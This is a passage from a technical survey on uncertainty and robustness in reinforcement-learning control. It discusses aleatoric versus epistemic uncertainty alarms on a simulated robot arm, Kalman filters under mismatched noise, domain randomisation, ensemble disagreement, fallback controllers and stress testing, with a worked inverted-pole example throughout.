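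This explanation is plausible, but a simpler one also fits the experiment. The penalty grows with the square of the disagreement, so if all the value estimates become ten times larger, the penalty becomes a hundred times larger and lowers them further. Anything that kept the critics' outputs small might have stopped this runaway process. The weight penalty keeps them small, but it has the same value in every state, so it does not estimate how random the traffic is in any of them. The result is good evidence that penalising disagreement alone can be dangerous in a noisy system, but weaker evidence that separating the uncertainties fixed the problem.

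In the theory, subtracting the weight term from the value estimate gives a cautious bound. The program adds the term instead, because the rewards for holding buses are already negative and subtracting it would lower the estimates further.

Zhang and Zheng also report that RE-SAC's value estimates had 62% less error than those of ordinary soft actor-critic. For each state, however, they counted only the critic closest to the true return, and there is no way to tell which critic that is when the controller is in use.

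### A robot arm with two alarms

*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of matching the response to the kind of uncertainty. It adds two alarms to a trained policy for a simulated robot arm that grasps and lifts a cube, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. One alarm is meant to respond to bad sensor readings and the other to changed dynamics. It sets up both alarms using 256,000 recorded steps of normal operation.

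The score for the first alarm, which Kumar and colleagues call aleatoric, is the Mahalanobis distance of the present readings from normal ones:

distance = √( (o − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (o − μ) ).

Here o is the list of readings, μ is their average in normal operation, and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. With one reading, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also accounts for which readings usually move together. Suppose two joint angles have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is about 1.0. If one is that far above and the other that far below, the distance is about 4.5, although each reading alone is ordinary. The alarm goes off when the distance exceeds the 95th percentile of distances in normal operation.

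The second score, called epistemic, comes from five networks that predict how the readings will change after an action:

score = √( average of (predicted change − observed change)² ).

The score is the error in the five networks' mean prediction, averaged over the readings that they predict reasonably well. It does not measure disagreement among the networks. To keep sensor noise from raising the score, Kumar and colleagues trained the networks on both clean and noisy readings, always using the change in the clean readings as the correct answer.

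With a threshold taken from the recorded data, the second alarm at first went off on more than 98% of steps in normal operation, because prediction errors were five to ten times larger when the policy was running than in the recorded data. Kumar and colleagues then ran the policy normally for 300 steps and set the threshold at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the scores, which reduced false alarms to below 1%.

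The first alarm replaces the present readings with an average of five new ones, and the second weakens the policy's actions by 30%. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 attempts in which the arm lifted the cube.

| Controller | No disturbance | Sensor noise | Doubled mass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Sensor correction at every step | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
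| Weaker actions at every step | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Both responses after either alarm | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Response matched to the alarm | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

Matched responses did best in every column with a disturbance, and the wrong response did worse than no response. Weaker actions reduced success under sensor noise from 63.8% to 58.4%, and sensor correction reduced success with the heavier cube from 72.4% to 64.8%. With 1,000 attempts per entry, chance would seldom produce gaps this large. The combined controller's drop with the heavier cube, from 72.4% to 70.1%, could on its own be due to chance, but the controller lost 2.3 to 3.4 points under all four changes in mass or friction that Kumar and colleagues tried.

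The matched controller also depended less on tuning. When Kumar and colleagues varied how much the controllers weakened actions, from 15% to 50%, the matched controller's success rate with both disturbances stayed between 79.1% and 80.4%. The combined controller's fell from 63.2% to 54.8%, because it weakened actions even when only the readings were faulty.

### How much of the result depends on the simulator

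The sensor correction would be impossible on a real arm because it uses the exact state, which only the simulator knows. It adds five new sets of sensor noise to that state and averages the results, which cuts the noise variance to a fifth. Kumar and colleagues chose this method to test the alarms without also testing a filter. They suggest a Kalman filter for real hardware.

A filter might be just as accurate as long as the model is right. For the pole with a = 1.1 and a noise variance of 1, a Kalman filter reduces the error variance to 0.174, slightly better than averaging five fresh readings. But the filter relies on the model. Combined with a policy that cancels the estimated lean, it amounts to a gain of 0.191, and the pole falls if a is really 1.3. With both disturbances at once, a real controller would have to filter its readings using a model that the other alarm has just shown to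 be wrong. The 80.4% in the last column depends most on the simulator's help.

The simulated correction also accounts for much of the harm in the mismatched case. When the readings are exact, averaging five noisy copies of the true state adds noise. This is probably why correction at every step lowered success from 100% to 97.4% even with no disturbance. A real filter could also do harm with a heavier cube, but for a different reason, and the loss might be much larger or smaller.

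The figures for mismatched responses come from controllers that applied one response at every step, not from controllers that responded incorrectly to an alarm. Constantly weakening the actions lowered performance by 11.4 points with no disturbance and by only 5.4 points under sensor noise. Most of that harm may come from weakening a policy that needs its full strength to grasp the cube.

An alarm for changed dynamics also doesn't indicate which change to the actions would help. Weaker actions helped with the cube, but they can make the pole fall. Suppose the policy has a gain k of 0.531 and a rises to 1.4. The unmodified policy keeps the pole up, since a − k = 1.4 − 0.531 = 0.869. Making the actions 30% weaker lowers k to 0.372 and raises a − k to 1.028, so the pole falls.

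The first score may also be misnamed. Mahalanobis distance measures how unfamiliar a reading is, and researchers usually treat unfamiliarity as a sign of missing knowledge. Zhang and Zheng use the same distance to find rare bus situations, where they expect epistemic risk to be highest. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on photographs and found that a method based on this distance recognised corrupted images best, probably because it was the only one trained to detect corruptions of that kind and strength. That method's scores did not correlate with disagreement between human labellers, a common measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

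The distance works as a noise alarm on the arm because normal operation had no such noise. If the 256,000 recorded steps had contained that noise, the alarm would not have gone off on about 95% of steps, even though the readings would have been just as random. A fixed, unknown sensor offset is epistemic, but it could also set off the "aleatoric" alarm. The simulated correction would remove this offset because it starts from the true state, while averaging real readings would not.

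The prediction-error score has a similar weakness, because the observed change is the difference between two noisy readings. With a noise variance of 1 per reading, even a perfect prediction of the true change has an average squared error of 2. Training on noisy readings cannot remove this error. The alarm still went off on only 1.8% of steps under sensor noise, perhaps because the recalibrated threshold was high enough that this error rarely exceeded it. Stronger noise could well set off both alarms.

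Kumar and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.048 as evidence that their two scores are independent. That figure comes not from the arm but from 21,324 detections of pedestrians in video, where they used similar scores to choose between large and small detection networks. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that correlation is a poor test. If noise and missing knowledge tend to occur together, accurate estimates of them should be correlated. A better test is to change one source at a time and check that only the matching estimate changes.

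The alarm rates on the arm are a test of this better kind.

| Disturbance | Sensor alarm, % of steps | Dynamics alarm, % of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 85.2 | 1.8 |
| Doubled mass | 6.1 | 12.4 |
| Both | 84.6 | 13.8 |

The sensor alarm's rate in normal operation was 4.8%, so the heavier cube hardly affected it. The dynamics alarm responded on few steps because the cube's mass matters only while the arm is gripping it. The alarms therefore located the fault well for these two disturbances.

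Part of the benefit of choosing a response also remains. The matched and combined controllers had the same alarms and the same unrealistic correction, so the correction alone cannot explain the gap between them. Under sensor noise, they differed mainly because the combined controller also weakened the actions, and it succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the matched controller. This supports separating sensor faults from changed dynamics, at least for one simulated task, but gives little support to the claim that the scores separate randomness from missing knowledge.

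### Doubts about a clean separation

Outside control, researchers have tested the standard estimators more thoroughly. Mucsányi and colleagues examined twelve methods that split an image classifier's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, so a photograph with a high aleatoric score usually had a high epistemic score too. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

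De Jong and colleagues trained classifiers on different amounts of data, which should change only the epistemic estimate, and on data with different shares of randomly swapped labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric one. A method based on learned variances failed badly because swapping labels also raised its epistemic estimate. An ensemble that measured uncertainty by entropy did better. On ImageNet, its epistemic estimate had a correlation of only 0.015 with the errors caused by swapped labels, but its aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.947 with the errors caused by changing the amount of data. An ensemble whose members all started from the same pretrained network did much worse.

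*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) also analyses a mathematical limit on how much uncertainty a small ensemble of classifiers can count as epistemic. Suppose five members choose between two labels and give the first an average probability of 0.99. They disagree most if four are certain of the first label and the fifth gives it 0.95. The total entropy is then 0.056, of which 0.040 is the average entropy of the members (the aleatoric part) and 0.016 is epistemic. The aleatoric part must be larger, whatever the true source of the doubt. Larger ensembles reduce the problem. With 100 members, 99 could be certain of the first label and one of the second, and the whole 0.056 would be epistemic.

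Controllers mostly predict continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds, so the benchmark in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to them. It keeps the inputs of 13 real datasets but generates the outputs from random functions with known noise, so the true uncertainties can be calculated. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. An evidential network, the general type that *SEVI* uses, was one of the two worst methods.

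Most of the methods measured how widely the plausible functions varied but did not capture the systematic error in their own predictions. Their estimates of the two uncertainties were usually more correlated than the true uncertainties, though Wizgall and colleagues found this problem less severe than Mucsányi's results had suggested. A low correlation did not guarantee accurate estimates, which is another reason not to rely on the 0.048 correlation from the pedestrian videos.

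The two uncertainties are hard to separate partly because of how they are defined. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that the meaning of an ensemble's disagreement depends on how a controller will use the ensemble. If the controller will use just one member, disagreement measures doubt about which member to trust, so it is epistemic. If the controller treats the whole ensemble as one model, the same disagreement is part of that model's spread of predictions, and there is no separate epistemic term.

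One proposed remedy is to stop deriving both estimates from the same predictions. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks with two sets of parameters, one trained to predict the errors that better training could remove and the other to predict lasting ambiguity in the labels. Separating the parameters greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks. More convincingly, the aleatoric estimate followed known ambiguity in the labels, while the epistemic estimate responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data. A robot's dynamics model would need an equivalent training signal for the noise, such as repeated readings of the same state.

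## How each kind of robustness fails under distribution shift

Designers choose the noise variance in a filter, the range of an uncertainty set and the threshold of an alarm based on conditions they measured or assumed before deploying the controller. If those conditions change, the damage depends on what changed.

| What changes | Example on the pole | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| The noise law (the probability distribution of the sensor errors) | Noise variance rises from 0.25 to 4 | The cost rises, but the pole stays up |
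| The dynamics, within the uncertainty set | a rises from 1.1 to 1.3 | The cost rises, at most to the calculated worst case |
| The dynamics, beyond the uncertainty set | a rises to 1.6 | The pole can fall |
| Conditions that keep changing | a jumps during a run | The controller acts on outdated knowledge |

### When the sensor gets noisier

In the earlier Kalman filter example, the prediction had a variance of 1 and the sensor noise a variance of 0.25, so the filter gave the reading a weight of K = 0.8 and expected an estimate with variance 0.2. Suppose rain raises the true noise variance to 4. The variance of the estimate's error is then

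(1 − K)² × 1 + K² × 4.

With K = 0.8, this is 0.04 + 2.56 = 2.6. The best weight for the noisier sensor is 0.2, which would give 0.8, and ignoring the sensor would give 1. The filter does much worse here than it would with no reading, and it does worse whenever the true noise variance exceeds 1.5. It still reports a variance of 0.2, which is thirteen times too small, so any part of the controller that relies on it will be overconfident.

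Overestimating the noise does less harm than underestimating it. A filter built for a noise variance of 4 has an error variance of 0.65 when the true noise variance is 0.25. It makes poor use of an accurate sensor but still does better than ignoring the sensor.

In the closed loop, errors in the estimate cause errors in the push. Suppose gusts of variance 1 also move the pole. The best gain for a sensor noise variance of 0.25 is then 0.92. If the noise variance rises to 4, the best gain falls to 0.48, which has an average cost of 3.1, while keeping the old gain has an average cost of 4.5. Without gusts, the best gain is 0.191 at every noise level, so a redesign would not help. Extra noise does not make the pole fall in either case, but a real motor has limited force, and a large enough error could move the pole too far for the motor to bring it back.

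Zhao and colleagues measured how learned policies perform when variation exceeds its training level. They trained PPO policies for the two-legged Walker2d, some in an unchanging simulator and some with variation of size 0.2 in one part of the control loop, then tested them with variation of size 0.2 and 0.4 in the same part. Each return in the table is an average over 12 policies.

| What varied | Test at 0.2, trained without variation | Test at 0.2, trained with it | Test at 0.4, trained without variation | Test at 0.4, trained with it |
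|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 2,522 | 3,036 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Actions | 2,096 | 3,044 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Dynamics, redrawn at every step | 3,134 | 3,225 | 2,529 | 2,660 |
| Dynamics, redrawn for each run | 3,229 | 2,985 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Training with noisy readings helped even when the noise was twice as strong as expected, but the return still fell by more than half, from 3,036 to 1,304. The policies with noisy actions lost about a third of their return. Noisy readings also made training fail more often on some of the other tasks, much as Glossop and colleagues later found on the cart-pole task.

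Robust-Gymnasium, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, covers many more tasks, over sixty, but gives less precise results. It can disturb the readings, rewards, actions and environment. In the HalfCheetah tests, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 was added to the readings or actions of PPO policies. Returns dropped quickly as the noise grew, especially when training had not included it. On the four-legged Ant, disturbing the readings every 50 steps did more harm than disturbing them every 100. The paper presents these results as curves, mostly from three random seeds, so the exact losses are uncertain.

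### Why averaging does not remove an offset

A sensor can also develop a constant offset, for instance after a knock. Filtering, like averaging 100 readings, reduces fresh noise but leaves the offset. Suppose a filter tracks an object that does not move and gives each new reading a fixed weight K. Noise of variance 1 leaves an error variance of

K / (2 − K),

which is 0.67 at K = 0.8 and 0.11 at K = 0.2. An offset of 1 leaves the estimate exactly 1 away from the truth at either weight. A lower weight only delays the error.

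An engineer can detect a change in noise variance by comparing the readings with the filter's predictions. In the rain example, the difference between the two should have a variance of 1.25, the sum of the prediction's variance and the noise variance. With the noisier sensor the variance is 5, and a few dozen readings would be enough to detect the change. The same check does not detect the offset, because once the estimate has settled in the wrong place, the readings match the filter's predictions.

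*Performance Analysis of Distributed Filtering under Mismatched Noise Covariances* (2024) cites a long line of work on filters with the wrong noise variance, including filters that correct the variance as they run. The difficulty for such filters is that wrong dynamics also widen the gap between readings and predictions. *Quantification of mismatch error in randomly switching linear state-space models* (2020) derives the error of a filter that uses the wrong dynamics. For a pole whose filter assumes a = 1.1, the same reasoning gives

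prediction error = 1.1 × (error of the last estimate) + (a − 1.1) × x.

The second term grows with the lean x and the sensor noise does not, so an engineer could check whether the gap is larger at larger leans, provided the pole leans far enough for the difference to show. A filter that wrongly treats the gap as noise will give the readings less weight just when the predictions have become unreliable.

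### Changes within the uncertainty set

The worst-case gain of 0.531 keeps the pole's cost at or below 0.69 after any shift that leaves a between 1.0 and 1.3. Domain randomisation offers a weaker assurance. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), a policy should work on a new system if the training range covers that system's true parameters. This assumes that training finds a good policy for the whole range.

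*GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. One was trained with the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times fixed, and the other with them varied by up to 10%. During training, the fixed-parameter policy had the higher reward, 428 compared with 398 for the randomised policy. On 1,000 test runs with the same variation, the randomised policy did better, averaging 643 compared with 440.

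*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports a larger difference on a physical cart and pole. Policies trained without randomisation had lower training losses but failed to swing the real pole anywhere near upright.

Walker2d is a counterexample. In the last row of Zhao and colleagues' table, the policies trained on varied dynamics had a lower average return than the others (2,985 against 3,229), even though the test at 0.2 drew its systems from the training distribution. The results varied so much between policies that the gap may be due to chance, but training on varied dynamics clearly gave no large benefit. Randomising the dynamics did help on average over five tasks.

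### Changes beyond the uncertainty set

Outside the set, no calculated limit applies. With a gain of 0.531, the pole's average cost is 0.69 at a = 1.3, 1.15 at 1.4 and 4.6 at 1.5. Beyond 1.531 the cost is infinite. The sensor may still be perfect and the policy may still push in the right direction. The policy pushes harder as the lean grows, but each push removes less lean than the dynamics add. At a = 1.6 the lean grows by 7% per step, so it doubles about every ten steps.

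This failure occurs only when a is above the range, because a smaller a makes the pole easier to control and the same gain still works well. A designer who is unsure where the range should end can therefore extend it further on the dangerous side, provided they know which side that is.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of policies beyond their training range. They gave the critic three versions of each simulated system, such as a pendulum with three arm lengths. At every training step, the program computed the next state in all three, and the critic learned from the least favourable. They then tested the policies on three larger changes. The robust policies beat ordinary ones in all nine tasks, and tripling the ordinary policy's training did not close the gap on the two tasks where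 the researchers tried it.

How well the robust policies generalised depended on the set of conditions they trained on. In the pendulum swing-up task, the training arms were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres long and the test arms were 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 metres. Mankowitz and colleagues replaced the longest training arm with one of 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0 metres, and performance improved as its length approached the test lengths. The 2.0-metre arm put the test lengths within the training range. The ordinary policy also improved when it trained on a longer arm, so part of the robust policy's lead came from comparing it with a policy trained on the shortest arm.

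Designers can also train against disturbances without specifying which parameters might change. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, 2021) adds an adversary to soft actor-critic. The adversary moves the next state by at most 0.007 in normalised units, in the direction that lowers the state's value. The robot's mass and friction were fixed during training and varied only in testing. The adversary widened the range of masses and frictions that the policies could handle on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but not on HalfCheetah or Humanoid. Replacing the adversary with Gaussian noise gave less consistent gains. No single limit on the size of the adversary's changes suited all five robots, and a designer who doesn't know how the dynamics will shift has no direct way to choose one.

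The obvious remedy is a wider training range, but this worsens performance at a = 1.1. If a might be as high as 1.9, the worst-case gain is 1.37, and the cost at a = 1.1 is 2.0, nearly five times the cost at a gain of 0.531. Stability also requires a − k to lie between −1 and 1, so no fixed gain can stabilise two poles whose values of a differ by 2 or more. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes the same dilemma for legged robots, where policies trained on a fixed range either become too cautious or fail badly when the real dynamics differ greatly from the simulated ones.

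Widening the parameter range also cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks, such as the soft-close damper on the office drawers. *Beyond Domain Randomization* points out that more data will not fix this if it is only used to adjust the simulator's existing parameters. Its proposed method runs several policies from simulation on the real robot, fits a new dynamics model to the resulting data, and continues training in that model. This can take the policy beyond the original range, but the robot has to survive those first runs under policies that have not yet adapted.

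### When conditions keep changing

A controller that identifies the system during operation does not need to know the new value of a in advance, but it needs time. Suppose the program estimates a afresh at each step and moves its running estimate 5% of the way towards the new value. If a jumps from 1.1 to 1.5, the running estimate after n steps is, on average,

1.5 − 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ.

Suppose also that the policy sets its gain to the running estimate minus the estimate's reciprocal, which is the best gain for that estimate. At a = 1.5 the pole stays up only if the gain exceeds 0.5, so the estimate has to reach 1.28. That takes 12 steps, during which any existing lean grows almost fivefold.

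Larger updates shorten the delay but make the estimate noisier, so no update size is best for both a steady system and a sudden change. If the estimate moves 20% of the way toward the latest measurement at each step, it reaches 1.28 in three steps and the lean grows only 1.6-fold. But the estimate then averages over fewer measurements. If their errors are independent, its variance in a steady system is 4.3 times as large, and the gain varies with this noise.

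If *a* changes steadily, an estimate with 5% updates keeps trailing the true value by about 19 steps' worth of change. Gu and colleagues tested a policy on the Ant robot while gravity continually swung between 9.81 and 19.62 m/s² and the wind varied by 20% either way. Even with OMPO, an algorithm designed for shifting dynamics, the policy performed much worse than under constant conditions.

A cautious fixed gain can keep the pole up during the delay. With a gain of 0.531, the pole stays up even after a jump to 1.5, since a − k is 0.969. A designer could therefore let the program raise the gain above 0.531 but not lower it below that. This limit raises the cost from 0.21 to 0.42 whenever a really is 1.1, so it is worthwhile only if jumps are likely or a fall would do serious damage.

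### Why an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

Many controllers use disagreement among the models in an ensemble as a warning that conditions have become unfamiliar. This works only if the models make different mistakes. They start from different weights and may train on different samples of the data, but they usually share a network design and the same gaps in the data.

Suppose the pole's true dynamics contain a small extra term:

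x_next = 1.1 x + 0.01 x³ + u.

At a lean of 1, the extra term adds only 0.01, which sensor noise easily hides. Five straight-line models fitted to leans between −1 and 1 might have slopes of 1.09, 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.11. For a lean of 10 and no push, they predict values from 10.9 to 11.1, with a standard deviation of 0.06, but the true value is 21. None of the five models can represent the extra term, so their disagreement does not reflect it.

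Neural networks can fit curves that linear models can't, but they need data to fit them correctly. A ReLU network, a very common type, becomes linear along any direction from zero once its input is far enough out. Several such networks may extrapolate differently, and their disagreement would then warn of possible error, but it need not be as large as the error itself.

### Tests on perturbed states, actions and dynamics

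Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether epistemic uncertainty rises when conditions change. They added four methods of estimating uncertainty to a standard value-learning algorithm and trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a two-link arm and land a spacecraft. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a single network and compares the resulting outputs. The ensemble method uses 80 networks. Deep kernel learning measures how far a state lies from learned reference points, and an evidential network estimates how common similar states were in training.

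In the simplest test, Gaussian noise replaced the state entirely. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network distinguished this noise from normal states very well, while dropout and the ensemble did so poorly. Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 80 networks made little difference on the cart and pole. Charpentier and colleagues also prove that, for deep kernel learning and the evidential network, uncertainty rises to a preset level for complete ignorance as a state moves infinitely far from the training data, a guarantee that dropout and ensembles lack.

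They then perturbed one part of the cart-and-pole system at a time, with a strength ε:

- State: they multiplied the readings by 1 + z, where z is Gaussian noise with spread ε.
- Action: they multiplied the force on the cart by a factor of the same form.
- Dynamics: they multiplied parameters such as gravity and pole length by a factor drawn evenly from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

Stronger perturbations of the state or action lowered the reward of every policy. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network consistently gave higher estimates of epistemic uncertainty when the states were perturbed. Perturbed actions were the hardest to detect, probably because these networks receive the state and the chosen action but not the force that reaches the cart. They can then detect a motor fault only after it has moved the cart into unfamiliar states. The proof does not help here, because a weak motor or a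 longer pole can make a run fail without producing an extreme reading.

The two kinds of uncertainty also led to different actions, and a policy that used epistemic uncertainty kept more of its reward under every kind of perturbation than one that used aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic policy drew one plausible version of the network at random and chose the action with the highest value under that version. The aleatoric policy added the predicted randomness of each action's outcome to that action's value, but this randomness gives no information about which action is better.

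The poor result for ensembles conflicts with the experiments of Sedlmeier and colleagues, who used ten networks with shared early layers. They moved the start and goal in a grid of rooms, or the landing pad of a spacecraft, and measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar cases caught. Ensembles scored up to 0.958 in the grid and 0.903 with the spacecraft, while dropout never exceeded 0.738. For the smallest change in the grid, the lowest ensemble score was 0.674, barely above the 0.667 that flagging every sample would score if half were unfamiliar, so small shifts went largely undetected. The two studies differ in too many ways for us to identify the cause of the conflict, but a moved landing pad is a more realistic change than pure noise.

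Later results suggest that distance from the training data matters most. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports how well disagreement among five learned models ranked their prediction errors. The correlation was 0.678 with actions from the trained policy, which stayed close to the training data, but only 0.027 with random actions, where disagreement gave almost no information about the errors. The models' predictions also drifted towards the training data and away from the real system's behaviour. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

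*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar conditions, therefore recommends treating disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and not as a complete test for anomalies. It also warns about another common detector, the autoencoder, which compresses a reading and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error is supposed to mark an unfamiliar reading, but a flexible autoencoder may also reconstruct unfamiliar readings accurately. The benchmark's detectors can take a whole transition (a state and what followed it) as input, which addresses the difficulty with perturbed actions.

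### Switching to a fallback controller

If a detector works, the system can hand control to a simpler, more cautious controller or, as Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest, to a human supervisor. Either way, the detector has to raise the alarm while recovery is still possible.

Suppose the pole's motor can push with a force of at most 5, and a is 1.6. The strongest push reduces the lean only if

1.6 x − 5 < x,

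which means x must be below 8.3. With a gain of 0.531, a lean of 2 grows past that point on the 22nd step. The detector and the fallback controller together have 21 steps. If a is 1.8, they have only four. The larger the shift, the easier it is to detect and the less time there is to respond. At 100 steps per second, 21 steps is about a fifth of a second, too short for a human.

A lower alarm threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. Sedlmeier and colleagues set theirs at the average uncertainty in training plus one standard deviation. If the training values follow a bell curve, about one in six ordinary steps exceeds that threshold, which would be too many for a controller that hands over control at the first alarm. A threshold does not transfer from one task to another. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, and Kumar and colleagues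 had to recalibrate their robot arm's alarm even between recorded data and live operation.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that uses a calibrated threshold to keep a robot away from states where its learned model is too uncertain. The filter measures uncertainty by how much the ensemble members' whole predicted distributions differ, because the plain variance of their predictions mixes random noise with missing knowledge. Noise that every member predicts therefore doesn't count as missing knowledge, but the filter also fails to detect errors that every member shares.

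The fallback also has to suit the fault. A controller that relies on the same broken sensor is no safer than the policy it replaces, and if the pole is heavier than expected, a gentler controller would let it fall sooner. Some systems have a safe state that needs no feedback. For example, a robot arm can usually stop, whereas a drone in flight needs feedback to stay in the air.

### Testing one source at a time, then together

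Zhao and colleagues' results show why a designer should vary each source separately. A single test that mixed noisy readings with changed dynamics would have hidden that training with variation helped with only one of them. Gu and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested three methods on a door-opening task in which the door's distance and handle height changed together. Zhang and colleagues' method of training against a learned adversary, designed for false readings, was less robust than one designed for misleading correlations in the environment.

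Testing each change separately does not predict what happens when several occur at once. At a gain of 0.531, the pole's cost is 0.42 when a is 1.1 and the noise variance is 1. Raising the noise variance to 4 adds 1.25, and raising a to 1.5 adds 4.2. Adding both increases to the original cost gives 5.9, but the actual cost with both changes is 18.6 because the slower recovery at a = 1.5 multiplies the effect of the noise. Learned policies need not follow this pattern. In the particle task of *HypEMBER*, a wrong parameter added almost nothing to the damage from noisy readings.

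Gu and colleagues note that few studies of robust reinforcement learning disturb more than one part of the loop. Their benchmark allows any combination that a task supports, but most of their experiments also disturb only one part at a time.

Zhao and colleagues warn against choosing a policy by its training score, based partly on a comparison of seven PPO variants. They correlated the variants' training return with their return under increasing variation, in five tasks and four parts of the loop, and the correlation was negative in 18 of the 20 cases. With only seven variants, any one of these correlations could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss.

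Tests are most useful if they continue until the policy fails. At a = 1.3, the edge of the uncertainty set, gains of 0.44 and 0.531 have similar costs of 0.74 and 0.69. But the pole falls at a = 1.44 with the lower gain and at 1.53 with the higher one, a difference that tests inside the set would not show. Tests should push the most uncertain parameter furthest. The LIGO team's simulated tests went beyond the training range for ground motion and delay, but not for the unstable resonance.
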